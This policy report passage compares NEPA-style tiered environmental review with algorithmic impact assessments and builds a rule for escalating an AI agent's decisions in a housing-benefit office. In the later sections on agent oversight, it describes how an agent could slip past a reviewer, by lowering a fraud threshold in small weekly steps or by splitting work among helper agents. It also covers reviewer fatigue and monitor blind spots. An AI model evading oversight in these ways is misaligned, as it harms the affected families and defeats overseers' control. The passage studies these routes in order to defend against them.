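The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, soon proposed something broader. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, cited NEPA as a model and applied the idea to automated decision systems throughout government. Before acquiring a system, an agency would:

1. publish its definition of "automated decision system";
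2. disclose the system's purpose, reach and timetable;
3. assess its own system for errors, bias and harm to the people affected;
4. plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was in use.

The public could then comment on the assessments and challenge inadequate ones. Agencies would also renew their assessments, whereas a NEPA review usually ends when the agency makes its decision.

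Reisman and colleagues wanted the duty to apply no matter how an agency got the system. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. A rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered that software. It might also not have covered surveillance technology that the police in New York and Los Angeles had bought with private foundation money.

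Most systems are included or excluded at the first step, when the agency defines which systems it will assess. A narrow definition could leave out a system that ranks families for child welfare visits, while a broad one might require the agency to assess its spam filter. Setting the definition is much like creating a categorical exclusion, except that an agency creating a categorical exclusion has to publish evidence that the excluded actions are normally harmless. A published definition lets outsiders see which kinds of systems are excluded, but it doesn't show that those systems are safe.

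### What AI documentation left out

Moss, Metcalf and colleagues observed in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) that algorithmic impact assessment was gaining support among government policymakers and company boards. Developers had also begun to publish *model cards*, short documents that report a model's performance, often by age, gender or race.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) argues that documentation for AI systems has inherited the weaknesses of environmental impact statements without their strengths. One strength was that agencies had to respond formally to public comments. The main weakness was that officials studied effects piecemeal, so a statement often became a justification for the project. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* describes similar complaints about early statements. One statement, for a pipeline,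 covered the ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine the effects on Inuit social life.

Another problem is that a model card describes a model at one moment. Unlike a pipeline, which stays where the agency studied it, an AI system can change after it is documented. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined several models and safety filters, some of which depended on feedback from users. A reader could learn little from a card for each part about how the whole chatbot behaved, or how it would behave after another month of feedback.

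Mehta and colleagues prefer a "Reward Report", in which designers state what they want the system to achieve and how it might fail, then log every change and keep checking its performance. Continued checking may also reveal harms that nobody could have predicted in an assessment written before launch. According to openparliament.ca, Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he feared the group of unforeseeable harms was "quite large". Mehta and colleagues make a good case that one-time documents are inadequate, though they don't measure whether continuous ones prevent more harm.

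Required disclosures can also be too vague to be useful. China requires companies to file short written answers about their algorithms. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined the public part of a filing about the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. They found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

### Three government screens

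The Canadian directive of 2019, the American memorandum of April 2025 and the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 all sort AI systems, but they use different triggers and assign the sorting to different people, as the table shows.

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | The intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education and policing |
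| Levels | Four, set by a score | High-impact or not | High-risk, unless the provider claims an exemption |
| Who sorts | The department | The agency | The provider, usually the developer |
| Demands at the top level | A person makes the final decision; a committee of ministers approves the system | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal | Risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
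| Evidence of use | Published questionnaires | Public lists of AI uses | None yet, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect |

In Canada, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score sets the system's impact level. Level I is for decisions with brief, reversible effects, and Level IV is for those with irreversible and perpetual effects. The system may decide without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

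The score has a fixed weight for each answer and a cut-off for each level, which CEQ's ten intensity factors lacked. Two officials who give the same answers will therefore get the same level. But because the tool adds up points, a system with one very serious danger and many harmless features can still get a low total, so a score of this kind might well have missed the danger at Macondo.

The questionnaire also gives credit for protective measures. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, the tool cuts the system's risk score by 15 percent. A system with 55 percent of the possible risk points would start at Level III, but the reduction would bring it to about 47 percent, which is Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The reduction works much like a mitigated FONSI and has the same weakness.

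Mehta and colleagues looked at a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. They found that it used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are "very high", with no room to elaborate, and included little about how the tool worked or why it might go wrong. They warned that the process might be mainly a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

Their criticism weakens the questionnaire more as a public record than as a screen. An official can choose a level of review without knowing every design detail, just as an agency can send a pipeline for assessment before surveying the fish it might affect. But the subjective questions are a problem for both purposes, because the department that wants the system also decides whether its stakes are high.

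In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling safety-critical parts of dams or power grids. An agency can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but it must document why. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive particular requirements. Agencies had a year to comply, and were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements by then.

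The list works like a categorical exclusion in reverse, because it names in advance the uses that normally need review. This default is safer for known dangers, since an official has to act to avoid the review. A use missing from the list is still reviewed only if someone recognizes that it meets the definition.

**The European Union.** Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider can claim that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

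- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the wording of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a person's assessment;
- prepare material for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling is therefore like an extraordinary circumstance under NEPA, but stricter, because the provider can't argue that the profiling is harmless in a particular case. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system before selling it. The authorities can ask for the documents and overrule the claim.

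The provider has an interest in claiming the exemption, which spares it most of the work. It may also know less than its customers about how they will use the product. A company might sell a program that ranks job applications for a recruiter, and call the ranking preparation. If the recruiter has 400 applications and reads only the first 20, the program has in effect rejected the other 380.

The American rule has a similar difficulty with the phrase "principal basis". In both schemes, a system is more likely to avoid the top level if a person makes the decision after seeing its output. This makes sense when the person actually considers the case, but an official who approves every recommendation in five seconds adds very little.

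All three schemes classify systems or particular uses of them, not single decisions. If one of them covered the hospital's purchasing system from the earlier example, the glove orders and the ten-year ventilator contract would normally get the same classification. A high classification might require human oversight of the system, but the hospital would still need its own rule for which purchases a person should see first.

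### Would this repeat NEPA's delays?

In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, AI policy writer Dean Ball directly compares these assessments with environmental review. He argues that environmental assessments have made building harder in America by treating construction projects as guilty until proven innocent, and that algorithmic assessments would do the same to software. He calls algorithmic assessments "perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI".

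Part of Ball's case rests on the word "impact", which he thinks assumes damage. This argument is weak, since CEQ's 1978 definition also counted beneficial effects. His point about general-purpose AI is much stronger. A bank's loan software does one job, but a small business might use the same language model to answer customers, write proposals and send invoices. Under some proposed laws, each use could need its own assessment. The work would often fall on the business, which knows far less about the model than its developer does. Ball thought a failed Connecticut bill was broad enough to cover plumbers and electricians.

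Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* warned that several states would consider laws requiring both AI developers and ordinary businesses to write impact assessments.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning NEPA. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, he told a federal agency in 2023 that it should encourage impact assessments but not require them. He cited a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost companies roughly $193,000 to $330,000 at first and $71,400 a year afterward.

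*The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations* (Chilson et al., 2022), which Thierer co-wrote, explains that those numbers cover the quality management systems the Act would require. These systems are a cost of the demanding top level, so the numbers don't show what it costs a company to find out that its product belongs at a lower one.

Chilson et al. also point out that developers release new versions of software weekly or even daily, and that certifying each one would slow improvements to "the speed of government". This is a serious problem for any review process modeled closely on NEPA, because a company with weekly releases would put out about 100 versions while a two-year impact statement was being prepared. Regulators could require a new review only when a change might affect the risk, but someone would have to screen the changes to identify those cases.

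Selbst had expected the objection about cost. He argued that the falling price of technology was the most likely reason for police to adopt it without thinking it through, so some expense would usefully slow them down. Many American police departments have ten or fewer officers and could not easily afford a study, but he doubted that they needed predictive software. If a state thought they did, it could help them write the statement.

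This argument is persuasive when police departments buy software because it is cheap, but less so when the software would replace something worse. Ball says that anyone judging an algorithm should ask "as opposed to what?" and compare its decisions with those people make now. If a bank's loan officers discriminate more than a lending program would, every month of review prolongs the discrimination.

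However, Selbst's proposal already includes that comparison. It requires the department to study the option of doing nothing, which he describes as the main way to ask whether the software would be better or worse than existing policing. The two disagree mostly about who should have to produce the evidence and whether the department should have it before using the software.

NEPA's record gives some support to each side. Exclusions are quick, so a duty to screen need not cause long delays, which occur mainly at the top level of review. An AI law would be more likely to cause similar delays if it sent many harmless systems to that level or let opponents challenge every assessment in court. Selbst wanted court challenges because he expected some police departments to resist and write skimpy statements. His proposal would be easier to enforce than a questionnaire, but it would also give departments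 more reason to write defensively.

Thierer's alternative is voluntary standards, company ethics boards and existing law. The R Street Institute (2023) gives two examples of outside boards, and neither is very reassuring. Google closed one in 2019, soon after announcing it, following protests about its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced in 2022 that it would develop Taser-equipped drones even though its board had recommended against them. Nine members resigned, and Axon then halted the project. The board affected the outcome only after the resignations became public, so it might have achieved nothing if its advice had stayed private.

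### AI that helps apply the exclusions

Federal agencies are also trying the reverse, using AI to speed up NEPA reviews. Inside EPA's *With Hill Talks In Limbo, Groups Step Up Efforts To Use AI* (2025) describes PermitAI, a set of tools from the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Its developers have made the laboratory's collection of 120,000 NEPA documents searchable, so an official working on a battery project could look up similar projects without reading thousands of old reviews.

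Representatives Scott Peters, a Democrat, and Dusty Johnson, a Republican, went further in a House bill, H.R. 4503. It would let agencies use AI to help determine whether an application is complete and whether a categorical exclusion can apply. It would also let AI help draft impact statements, with human oversight.

Boon Sheridan, a former CEQ employee who works on permitting technology, told Inside EPA that he had few concerns about using the collection at this stage. He said that a person would review the results, and that agencies had found the documents good enough to publish and the documents had met legal standards. He described the data as free of bias and errors.

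That is much too generous for a tool that recommends exclusions, though it may be fair for a search tool, which only has to find the right documents. Most exclusions have never been tested in court. The documents also record what officials decided, usually without any later check on whether the project did harm. A model trained on them would learn to sort projects as officials did, including their mistakes. If it had been trained on the Gulf drilling plans approved before 2010, it would very likely have recommended an exclusion for Macondo.

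Missing documents also limit NEPA datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation* explains that an earlier University of Arizona project could not build a complete database because many exclusions and assessments were not public or were too hard to obtain. The Pacific Northwest laboratory's earlier model covered only full impact statements. The newer collection is broader, but it still can't include exclusions that were never documented.

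Old reviews may also be outdated guides for writing new ones. Fred Wagner, an adviser at the engineering firm Jacobs, which is building its own AI tools, told Inside EPA that past documents contain useful information but are less suitable as templates now that agencies want much shorter reviews. Screening would have the same problem, because an AI trained on decisions made under the 1978 definition of "significant" might apply factors that an agency has since dropped.

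According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on the Potential for Online and Digital Technologies*, a tool that automates parts of the screening can help an agency with actions that involve no other agency and no public comment, but would be of little use for more complicated ones. Such a tool would mostly handle routine actions, where it could save time on a great many cases. Outsiders are least likely to see these cases, so a repeated error could last a long time.

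The Council on Environmental Quality also advises agencies to release a simple version of new software quickly and fix it as users complain. The Agriculture Department took two months to build a tool for tracking reviews. Releasing early and fixing later works well for a tracker, because its users notice when a project is missing. It is riskier for a screening tool, because an applicant who wrongly gets an exclusion has no reason to complain.

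The legal doubts are mainly about whether agencies can explain AI-assisted reviews. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, argues that courts may reject these reviews if the agency can't trace the reasoning or show meaningful public input. She writes mostly about full impact statements, but cites research finding that more than half of NEPA lawsuits against the Forest Service alleged that it had improperly omitted a statement or an assessment. A tool that recommends exclusions would therefore assist with the kind of decision that the Service's opponents have challenged most often.

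Saren expects that judges could examine AI-generated reviews more closely because the Supreme Court ended its general policy of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024. Closer review is uncertain, however, because a year later the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of NEPA studies. Even a deferential court expects a reasonable explanation, so a judge might accept an exclusion if an official had checked the AI's recommendation and given reasons, but would find it harder to accept one justified only by the software's output.

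Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) suggests that AI will change government reviews less than people expect, and that most of the change will happen outside the agencies. For example, a company could ask an AI to compare its plan with all 2,000 or so exclusions and suggest changes until the plan fits one. Some changes, such as moving a battery off a wetland, would reduce the harm, but others would only bring the plan within the exclusion's wording.

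An agency could reduce the danger by using AI only to find reasons for more review. The software might compare a proposed site with maps of wetlands and protected species, then alert the official to a possible extraordinary circumstance. A false alarm would take some time to check. A missed wetland would leave the official no worse off than without the software, as long as the official still looked for wetlands. If the software could also approve exclusions by itself, it might miss a wetland that no official had looked for.

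## How would AI decisions be sorted under such a screen?

Suppose a city's housing-benefit office manages its records with an AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent proposes correcting a misspelled address, suspending one family's payment, and changing the rule that selects applicants for fraud checks.

Government schemes that classify whole systems would treat all three alike, so the office needs a rule for sorting individual decisions. The rule below was invented for this report, and no office uses it. It combines NEPA's levels of review with the instructions AI developers already publish about when an agent must ask a person first.

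### What developers already publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Before a long task, the agent and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. Once the user agrees, the agent can reserve the hotel without asking again.

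OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to confirming everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence of this from Claude Code, a program in which the AI model Claude writes and runs software on a user's computer. Users approved 97 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without warning, replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

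These results fit the worry that over-escalation makes review less effective, but Anthropic published them to explain why it was about to show users fewer requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could account for part of the decline. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones, though they may also reject a plan because they would do the job differently.

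Both companies therefore let their agents do most routine work without asking. In Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic applies a fixed order, with some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules allow or block particular actions.
2. The agent may read files, and may edit those in its working folder.
3. A second AI model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else.

The first two steps work much like categorical exclusions, and the third is closer to an environmental assessment. Changes to certain protected files go to the classifier even if the user's rules would allow them, which is the counterpart to extraordinary circumstances.

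OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the agent works freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. The paper also gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
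|---|---|
| The agent acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The second agent approved the action | 713 |
| The second agent refused, and the first found a safer way | 4 |
| The second agent refused, and the first stopped to ask the user | 3 |

About 93 percent of the actions went ahead without review, close to the 95 percent of NEPA analyses that are exclusions. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the share of actions that skip review depends on the task and the settings. Neither figure shows whether the sorting was correct. At the top level, the shares are very different. Full impact statements make up somewhat less than 1 percent of NEPA analyses, while only 3 of these 10,000 actions (0.03 percent) reached a person.

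Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, relies more on case-by-case judgment. It lists eight considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Like CEQ's ten intensity factors, the eight have no weights or cut-offs. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. An office could reasonably divide its decisions the same way, applying firm rules to those that are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous and judgment to the rest.

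But the housing office could not simply copy the companies' permission settings, which mainly concern software work. The actions that Anthropic's classifier blocks by default include mass deletion of stored data and changes to shared computer systems, but not stopping a family's rent money. Correcting an address and suspending a payment might each change a single line in the office's database, so the office would have to define its classes by what happens to people rather than by the type of command.

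### A rule for single decisions

Under the constructed rule, the office would sort each decision in four steps:

1. If the decision is on a list of actions that a person must always approve, send it to full review.
2. If it fits an excluded class and has no extraordinary circumstances, let the agent act and keep a record.
3. Otherwise, hold the decision for a quick check against nine factors.
4. If any one factor is serious, or the checker still can't tell, send the decision to full review. If not, let the agent act.

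The agent that proposed the decision should not do the quick check. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimize the main agent to finish the user's task, which pressures it to treat an approval as an obstacle. Federal agencies have the same conflict of interest when they review their own projects.

Step 4 also fills the gap NEPA leaves when an effect is still unknown after an assessment. It requires more review for any decision that remains unclear.

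| Factor | What the checker considers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people the decision affects, and where | NEPA, from "context" |
| Severity | How badly it could damage someone's health, safety, home or income | NEPA, extended from public health and safety |
| Reversibility | Whether the office can undo it before it does lasting harm | New |
| Vulnerable people | Whether those affected would suffer unusually badly or find it hard to object | New, though NEPA gave extra weight to fragile places and species |
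| Expert dispute | Whether informed people disagree about the effects | NEPA, from "highly controversial" |
| Uncertainty | Whether the effects are hard to predict or the case is unlike earlier ones | NEPA |
| Precedent | Whether it settles how the office will handle later cases | NEPA |
| Accumulation | Whether it adds to other decisions that are small by themselves | NEPA |
| Legality | Whether it may break a law | NEPA, extended beyond environmental law |

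The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 factor on beneficial effects works better as an instruction for the whole table than as a separate entry. For example, the money the city saves by suspending a payment should not make the harm to the family look smaller. The factor for historic places has no obvious equivalent in a benefits office.

A single serious factor is enough for full review because in a points system, as perhaps in Canada's questionnaire, many harmless features can hide one great danger. This rule will also send some harmless decisions to full review. If each factor wrongly looked serious in 2 percent of harmless cases, and the mistakes were independent, about 17 percent of harmless decisions would go to full review. An office could probably handle that rate for the unusual cases that reach step 3, but not for routine decisions such as spelling corrections, so the screen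 needs well-chosen exclusions.

The next table shows how the rule sorts the agent's three proposals, along with two variations.

| Decision | Deciding factors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled address | None | The agent acts alone |
| Correct the address of someone hiding from an abuser | Severity, reversibility, vulnerable people | Full review by a person |
| Suspend a family's payment | Severity, reversibility, vulnerable people | Full review by a person |
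| Ask the family to confirm its address while payments continue | None serious | Quick check |
| Change the rule for fraud checks | Reach, precedent, possibly legality | Full review by a collective body |

### Correcting an address

The office might exclude spelling corrections to street names from review if the new spelling matches the postal database and the address still refers to the same building. The agent could change "Mapel Street" to "Maple Street" but not move someone from apartment 12 to apartment 21.

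A broader class, such as "updating a client's record", would be much more dangerous because it would also cover changes to the bank account that receives the payments. Software developers often define permissions too broadly. Anthropic found that about 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run almost any program. Claude Code's auto mode sets such rules aside, and OpenAI advises users to write narrow ones.

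Now suppose the account belongs to a woman hiding from an abusive former partner. The agent's correction is accurate, but the office's software automatically mails a confirmation to every adult on the claim, and the former partner is still listed. The confirmation would reveal her address to him. The decision changes only one letter of a street name on one account, but it could get her killed, and the disclosure could not be undone. This is an extraordinary circumstance, and a person trained to handle protected records should decide what to do.

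The agent can't recognize the danger if nothing in the record reveals it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a similar weakness, where the classifier may allow a risky action because it lacks context. The office could put a marker on protected accounts that stops the agent without giving the reason. Staff would have to keep the markers up to date, and anyone who saw one would know that the client had something to hide. The marker also wouldn't protect clients in hiding who had never told the office about the danger.

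A better fix is to narrow the class, so that the agent may correct a spelling only if the change triggers no letter and isn't copied to another system. That would protect all 100 clients from this danger, whether or not anyone recognized them as exceptions. It would take more staff time, because a clerk would have to approve each confirmation letter, and other city departments would keep the wrong spelling for longer. The office should still use the markers as well, because the class definition may not cover unforeseen dangers.

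Even a well-defined class may stop being safe when the developer replaces the model. The office might have created the exclusion after clerks checked 3,000 of the agent's corrections and found no mistakes. Those results came from the old model, and a new one might start changing unusual street names to more common ones. Federal agencies have less of this problem because they can usually assume that next year's snow fence will behave like last year's.

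Developers' permission rules can have the same problem. On several cloud services, Anthropic offers auto mode for Claude Sonnet 5 "or later" and Opus 4.7 "or later", so future versions would seem to qualify without a new decision. Yet when Anthropic reported an outside comparison of Claude Code with Codex, it gave the exact version of each program and noted that a newer release of OpenAI's reviewer could change the results. Anthropic presumably tests new models before releasing them, and the classifier still reviews their riskier actions. But a housing office can't know whether those tests included anything like its own work.

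The best repair is to let every exclusion lapse when the model, its instructions or its tools change. The office would run the new version on saved cases with known answers, then let the agent propose real corrections for a short time without making them. If the results were good, the office would restore the exclusion. The office could also add an expiry date, following OpenAI, which requires a "shutdown timer" in every scope of autonomy so that the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. An expiry date alone would not be enough, because the developer might replace the model the day after the office renewed the exclusion.

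The rarer the mistake an office wants to catch, the more cases it must retest. If the new version wrongly changed one address in 1,000, a test of 300 cases would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time, and a test of 3,000 about 5 percent. For spelling corrections, a computer can compare 3,000 answers in minutes. If a clerk had to spend five minutes judging each case, the same test would take 250 hours. An office that received a new model every few months might then spend more time on testing than the exclusion saved. It could keep the old version longer, but it would go without any improvements in the new one, and the developer might eventually withdraw the old one.

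### Suspending a family's payment

Suppose the family has not answered a letter, and its landlord has advertised the apartment online. The agent concludes that the family has moved out and proposes to stop the payment. The decision affects only one household, but if the agent is wrong, the family could lose its home. The office should therefore put suspensions on the list in step 1, and a caseworker should review the file before the payment stops.

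The office can restart the payment the next day and repay whatever the family missed. Whether that is a good objection depends on how the office treats reversibility, which was not one of CEQ's ten factors. NEPA requires a full impact statement to describe irreversible commitments of federal resources, but this requirement applies only after an agency has decided to write the statement.

Reversibility belongs in an AI screen because correcting a mistake afterward can sometimes replace review beforehand. Suppose a wrong decision does harm *h* per day, the office takes *t* days to find and reverse it, and harm *r* remains even then. The total harm is:

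*h* × *t* + *r*

A successful review beforehand avoids all of this, whereas faster correction reduces only *t*. Review beforehand is therefore most valuable when *r* is large or the mistake is likely to go unnoticed. For an ordinary misspelling, *h* is tiny and *r* is close to zero, so the office can fix misspellings as they come up. For the woman in hiding, *r* could be the loss of her life. For the family, *h* is small until the rent is due and then rises quickly, and an eviction could stay on the parents' record long after the city had repaid them.

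Both developers already use reversibility in this way. OpenAI wants its models to prefer actions that are easy to undo, and Anthropic's classifier by default blocks an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the agent started work.

The danger is that nearly every change to a database looks reversible, because someone can type the old value back in. An office that wanted to avoid review could use this argument for almost anything. The Department of Energy's treatment of construction damage has a similar weakness, because it depends on a forecast that nature will recover. The best repair is to count a decision as reversible only if:

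- the office can restore the earlier situation;
- someone is likely to notice a mistake in time;
- the people affected will get back what they lost in the meantime.

The suspension fails the third condition if the family has already lost its home. It may also fail the second, because some families will assume that the city must be right. This repair would require the office to do more reviews, notify people of decisions, and check a sample of the decisions that nobody questions.

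The agent could also propose a milder action. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent suggests archiving them so the user can still recover them. The housing agent could ask the family to confirm its address within two weeks and keep paying in the meantime. The quick check would probably be enough for that letter.

This works like a mitigated FONSI and is safe only if the payments continue, so the office should block the agent from stopping them without a caseworker's approval. If the family receives $1,000 a month and one in four families in this position has moved out, two more weeks of payments would cost the city about $125 per case on average. This seems a fair price for not cutting off the three in four that have not moved.

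Review can do harm by delaying help. If the agent recommends an emergency payment to a tenant who faces eviction on Friday, a review that finishes on Monday comes too late. Anthropic says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. The office should decide in advance what happens during review for each class of decision. If the agent proposes suspending a payment, the payment should continue until the review is finished. If it proposes an emergency payment, the office might release a small amount immediately, though this would sometimes pay people who did not qualify.

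### Changing the rule for fraud checks

If the office gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and investigates those who score above 80, the agent might propose lowering the threshold to 60. Nobody would lose a payment that day, and an official could restore the old threshold in seconds. A screen based only on immediate harm to individuals would let the agent go ahead.

But the new threshold would apply to every future applicant, and it might be illegal if, for example, most of the extra people it selected were disabled. A bad threshold could lead to hundreds of wrong suspensions, each affecting a family. The decision should therefore go to a collective body that can set policy for the office.

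The precedent factor matters more here than it did under NEPA. After an agency permits a first pipeline across a valley, an official still has to consider the second one, but once the office changes the threshold, its software automatically applies the new number to everyone. Anthropic makes a related argument that Claude's answers are more like policies than individual choices because so many people send similar requests, and it suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message.

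Applied strictly, this argument would make every decision a precedent, since an agent that corrects one address a certain way will probably correct others the same way. The office could limit the factor to decisions that change a rule, threshold or instruction that later decisions will use, but it would then miss informal precedents, such as an agent copying the reasoning from its own earlier case notes.

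A change in the threshold may also be harder to reverse than it looks. The office finds fraud only among the people it investigates. If the new rule sends investigators mainly to one neighborhood, they will find more fraud there, and the figures will seem to confirm the rule. The office could guard against this by also investigating a few applicants at random, but then some innocent people would be investigated without any grounds for suspicion.

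The agent could also get around the screen in small steps, lowering the threshold by one point a week instead of 20 points at once. A checker who compared each change only with the previous week's number could approve all 20 as trivial. This could happen unintentionally, because an agent told to find more fraud might make a small adjustment every week.

CEQ's 1978 rules banned this kind of splitting. Anthropic recognizes the same danger from users who divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and suggests that Claude think about its responses as broad policies. This advice is useful, but it depends on the model recognizing the pieces. A reviewer that sees only some of the agent's actions may miss the pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviewer evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary, so it would not see a series of steps inside the sandbox.

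The simplest fix for thresholds is to compare each proposed number with the last one people approved. If the agent may move the threshold up to three points from that number, the first three weekly changes can go ahead, but the fourth goes to full review. This adds little work, though a three-point limit will sometimes stop a harmless change.

If the agent proposes 400 suspensions in a week when 20 would be normal, a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find each convincing and never ask why there are so many. The office should therefore keep a running count that the agent can't alter, and treat an unusual number of suspensions as one large decision. The count must include every agent working for the office, since an agent could otherwise divide the work among several helpers. OpenAI similarly requires that any agents to which the first one delegates work stay within the same scope.

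Totals are harder to design than a limit on one number, because someone has to choose which decisions to count together. A citywide count of suspensions might look normal even if nearly all of them fell on one apartment building. Counting by building, neighborhood and reason would catch more patterns but also produce more false alarms, especially after a busy holiday period.

The factor for expert dispute has a different weakness, because organized groups can fake a dispute. Suppose a landlords' association opposes the new threshold and sends the office 5,000 copies of the same letter. If the office went by the number of objections, any group with a mailing list could delay a harmless change, and it could use an AI system to word each letter differently.

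Meanwhile, one caseworker might notice that the score goes up each time an applicant moves, so the lower threshold would select many people who had fled abusers. She has no organization behind her, but her objection is much more serious. Most courts read "highly controversial" to mean a dispute about effects, which would favor her over the landlords.

The office could do the same by counting any objection that identifies a specific effect, offers some evidence and has not yet received an adequate answer, regardless of who sent it or how many others agreed. Someone would have to read all the objections to find those that qualify, although software could group identical letters. People with money and expertise would still find it easier to produce evidence, so the office should also accept first-hand accounts from applicants and staff, even though these take longer to verify.

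This repair works for rules but not for most individual cases, because experts are unlikely to write to the office about one family's payment. In those cases, the office could have a second AI model judge the same facts without seeing the first model's conclusion. If the models disagreed, a person would have to settle the dispute. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the decision was right, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The office would also have to pay for a second judgment in every case, including the many where the models agree.

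## Who would review escalated AI decisions, and who would check the sorting?

Under NEPA, federal agencies exclude about 95 percent of their actions from detailed review, assess about 4 percent and write full impact statements for about 1 percent. If an AI system made a million decisions a day and its operator copied those shares, people would have to review 50,000 decisions daily.

| | Reviews a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
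|---|---|---|---|
| Short check | 40,000 | 15 minutes | 10,000 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 4 hours | 40,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | | 50,000 |

This would take 6,250 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. At $50 an hour, it would cost $2.5 million a day, or $2.50 for each decision the system made. A bank might pay that to check mortgages, but nobody would pay it to check spelling corrections. An operator with this many routine decisions can't send the same shares of them to review as NEPA does.

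Full reviews take up 80 percent of the hours, so the operator would save the most time by sending fewer decisions to full review. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown of its coding agent's work, only 3 actions in 10,000 reached a person. At that rate, a million decisions would produce 300 full reviews, which 150 people could do. But a second AI agent had already judged 720 of every 10,000 actions, so sending so few to a person is safe only if that agent judges well.

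Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An operator would still have to decide how much impact or uncertainty is enough to require review.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule is to escalate a decision when the harm that review is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

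*q* × *p* × *H* > *C* + *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the decision is harmful, *H* is the harm it would then do, and *q* is the share of that harm a review would prevent. *C* is the cost of the review and *D* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a mistake would do $100,000 of harm, a review would prevent half of it, and the review and delay together cost $70. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, a review prevents $50 of harm on average, so the system should go ahead without one. If two in 1,000 are harmful, a review prevents $100 and is worth doing. The break-even point is about one harmful decision in 700.

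The break-even point depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If *q* were that low, the break-even point would rise to about one in 190, and the operator should escalate only much riskier decisions. The operator might gain more by improving its reviewers' performance than by sending them more cases.

The $70 also assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose an office can do 100 reviews a day, all of the same length, and 300 decisions pass the test. It should choose the 100 reviews that prevent the most harm. If the least valuable of these prevents $180 of harm, the threshold effectively rises from $70 to $180, and the break-even point from one in 700 to about one in 280. The office should also consider hiring, because the next few reviews would each cost $70 and prevent almost $180 of harm.

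More reviews can make a system less safe if tired reviewers miss more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 cases and then became steadily less reliable. When the software escalated everything, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 percent when it escalated only 64 percent of the actions. Turan assumed the decline in attention rather than measuring it in people, so an operator can't use the simulation to find the best escalation rate. But it shows why the formula is incomplete, since each extra case may lower *q* for all the others.

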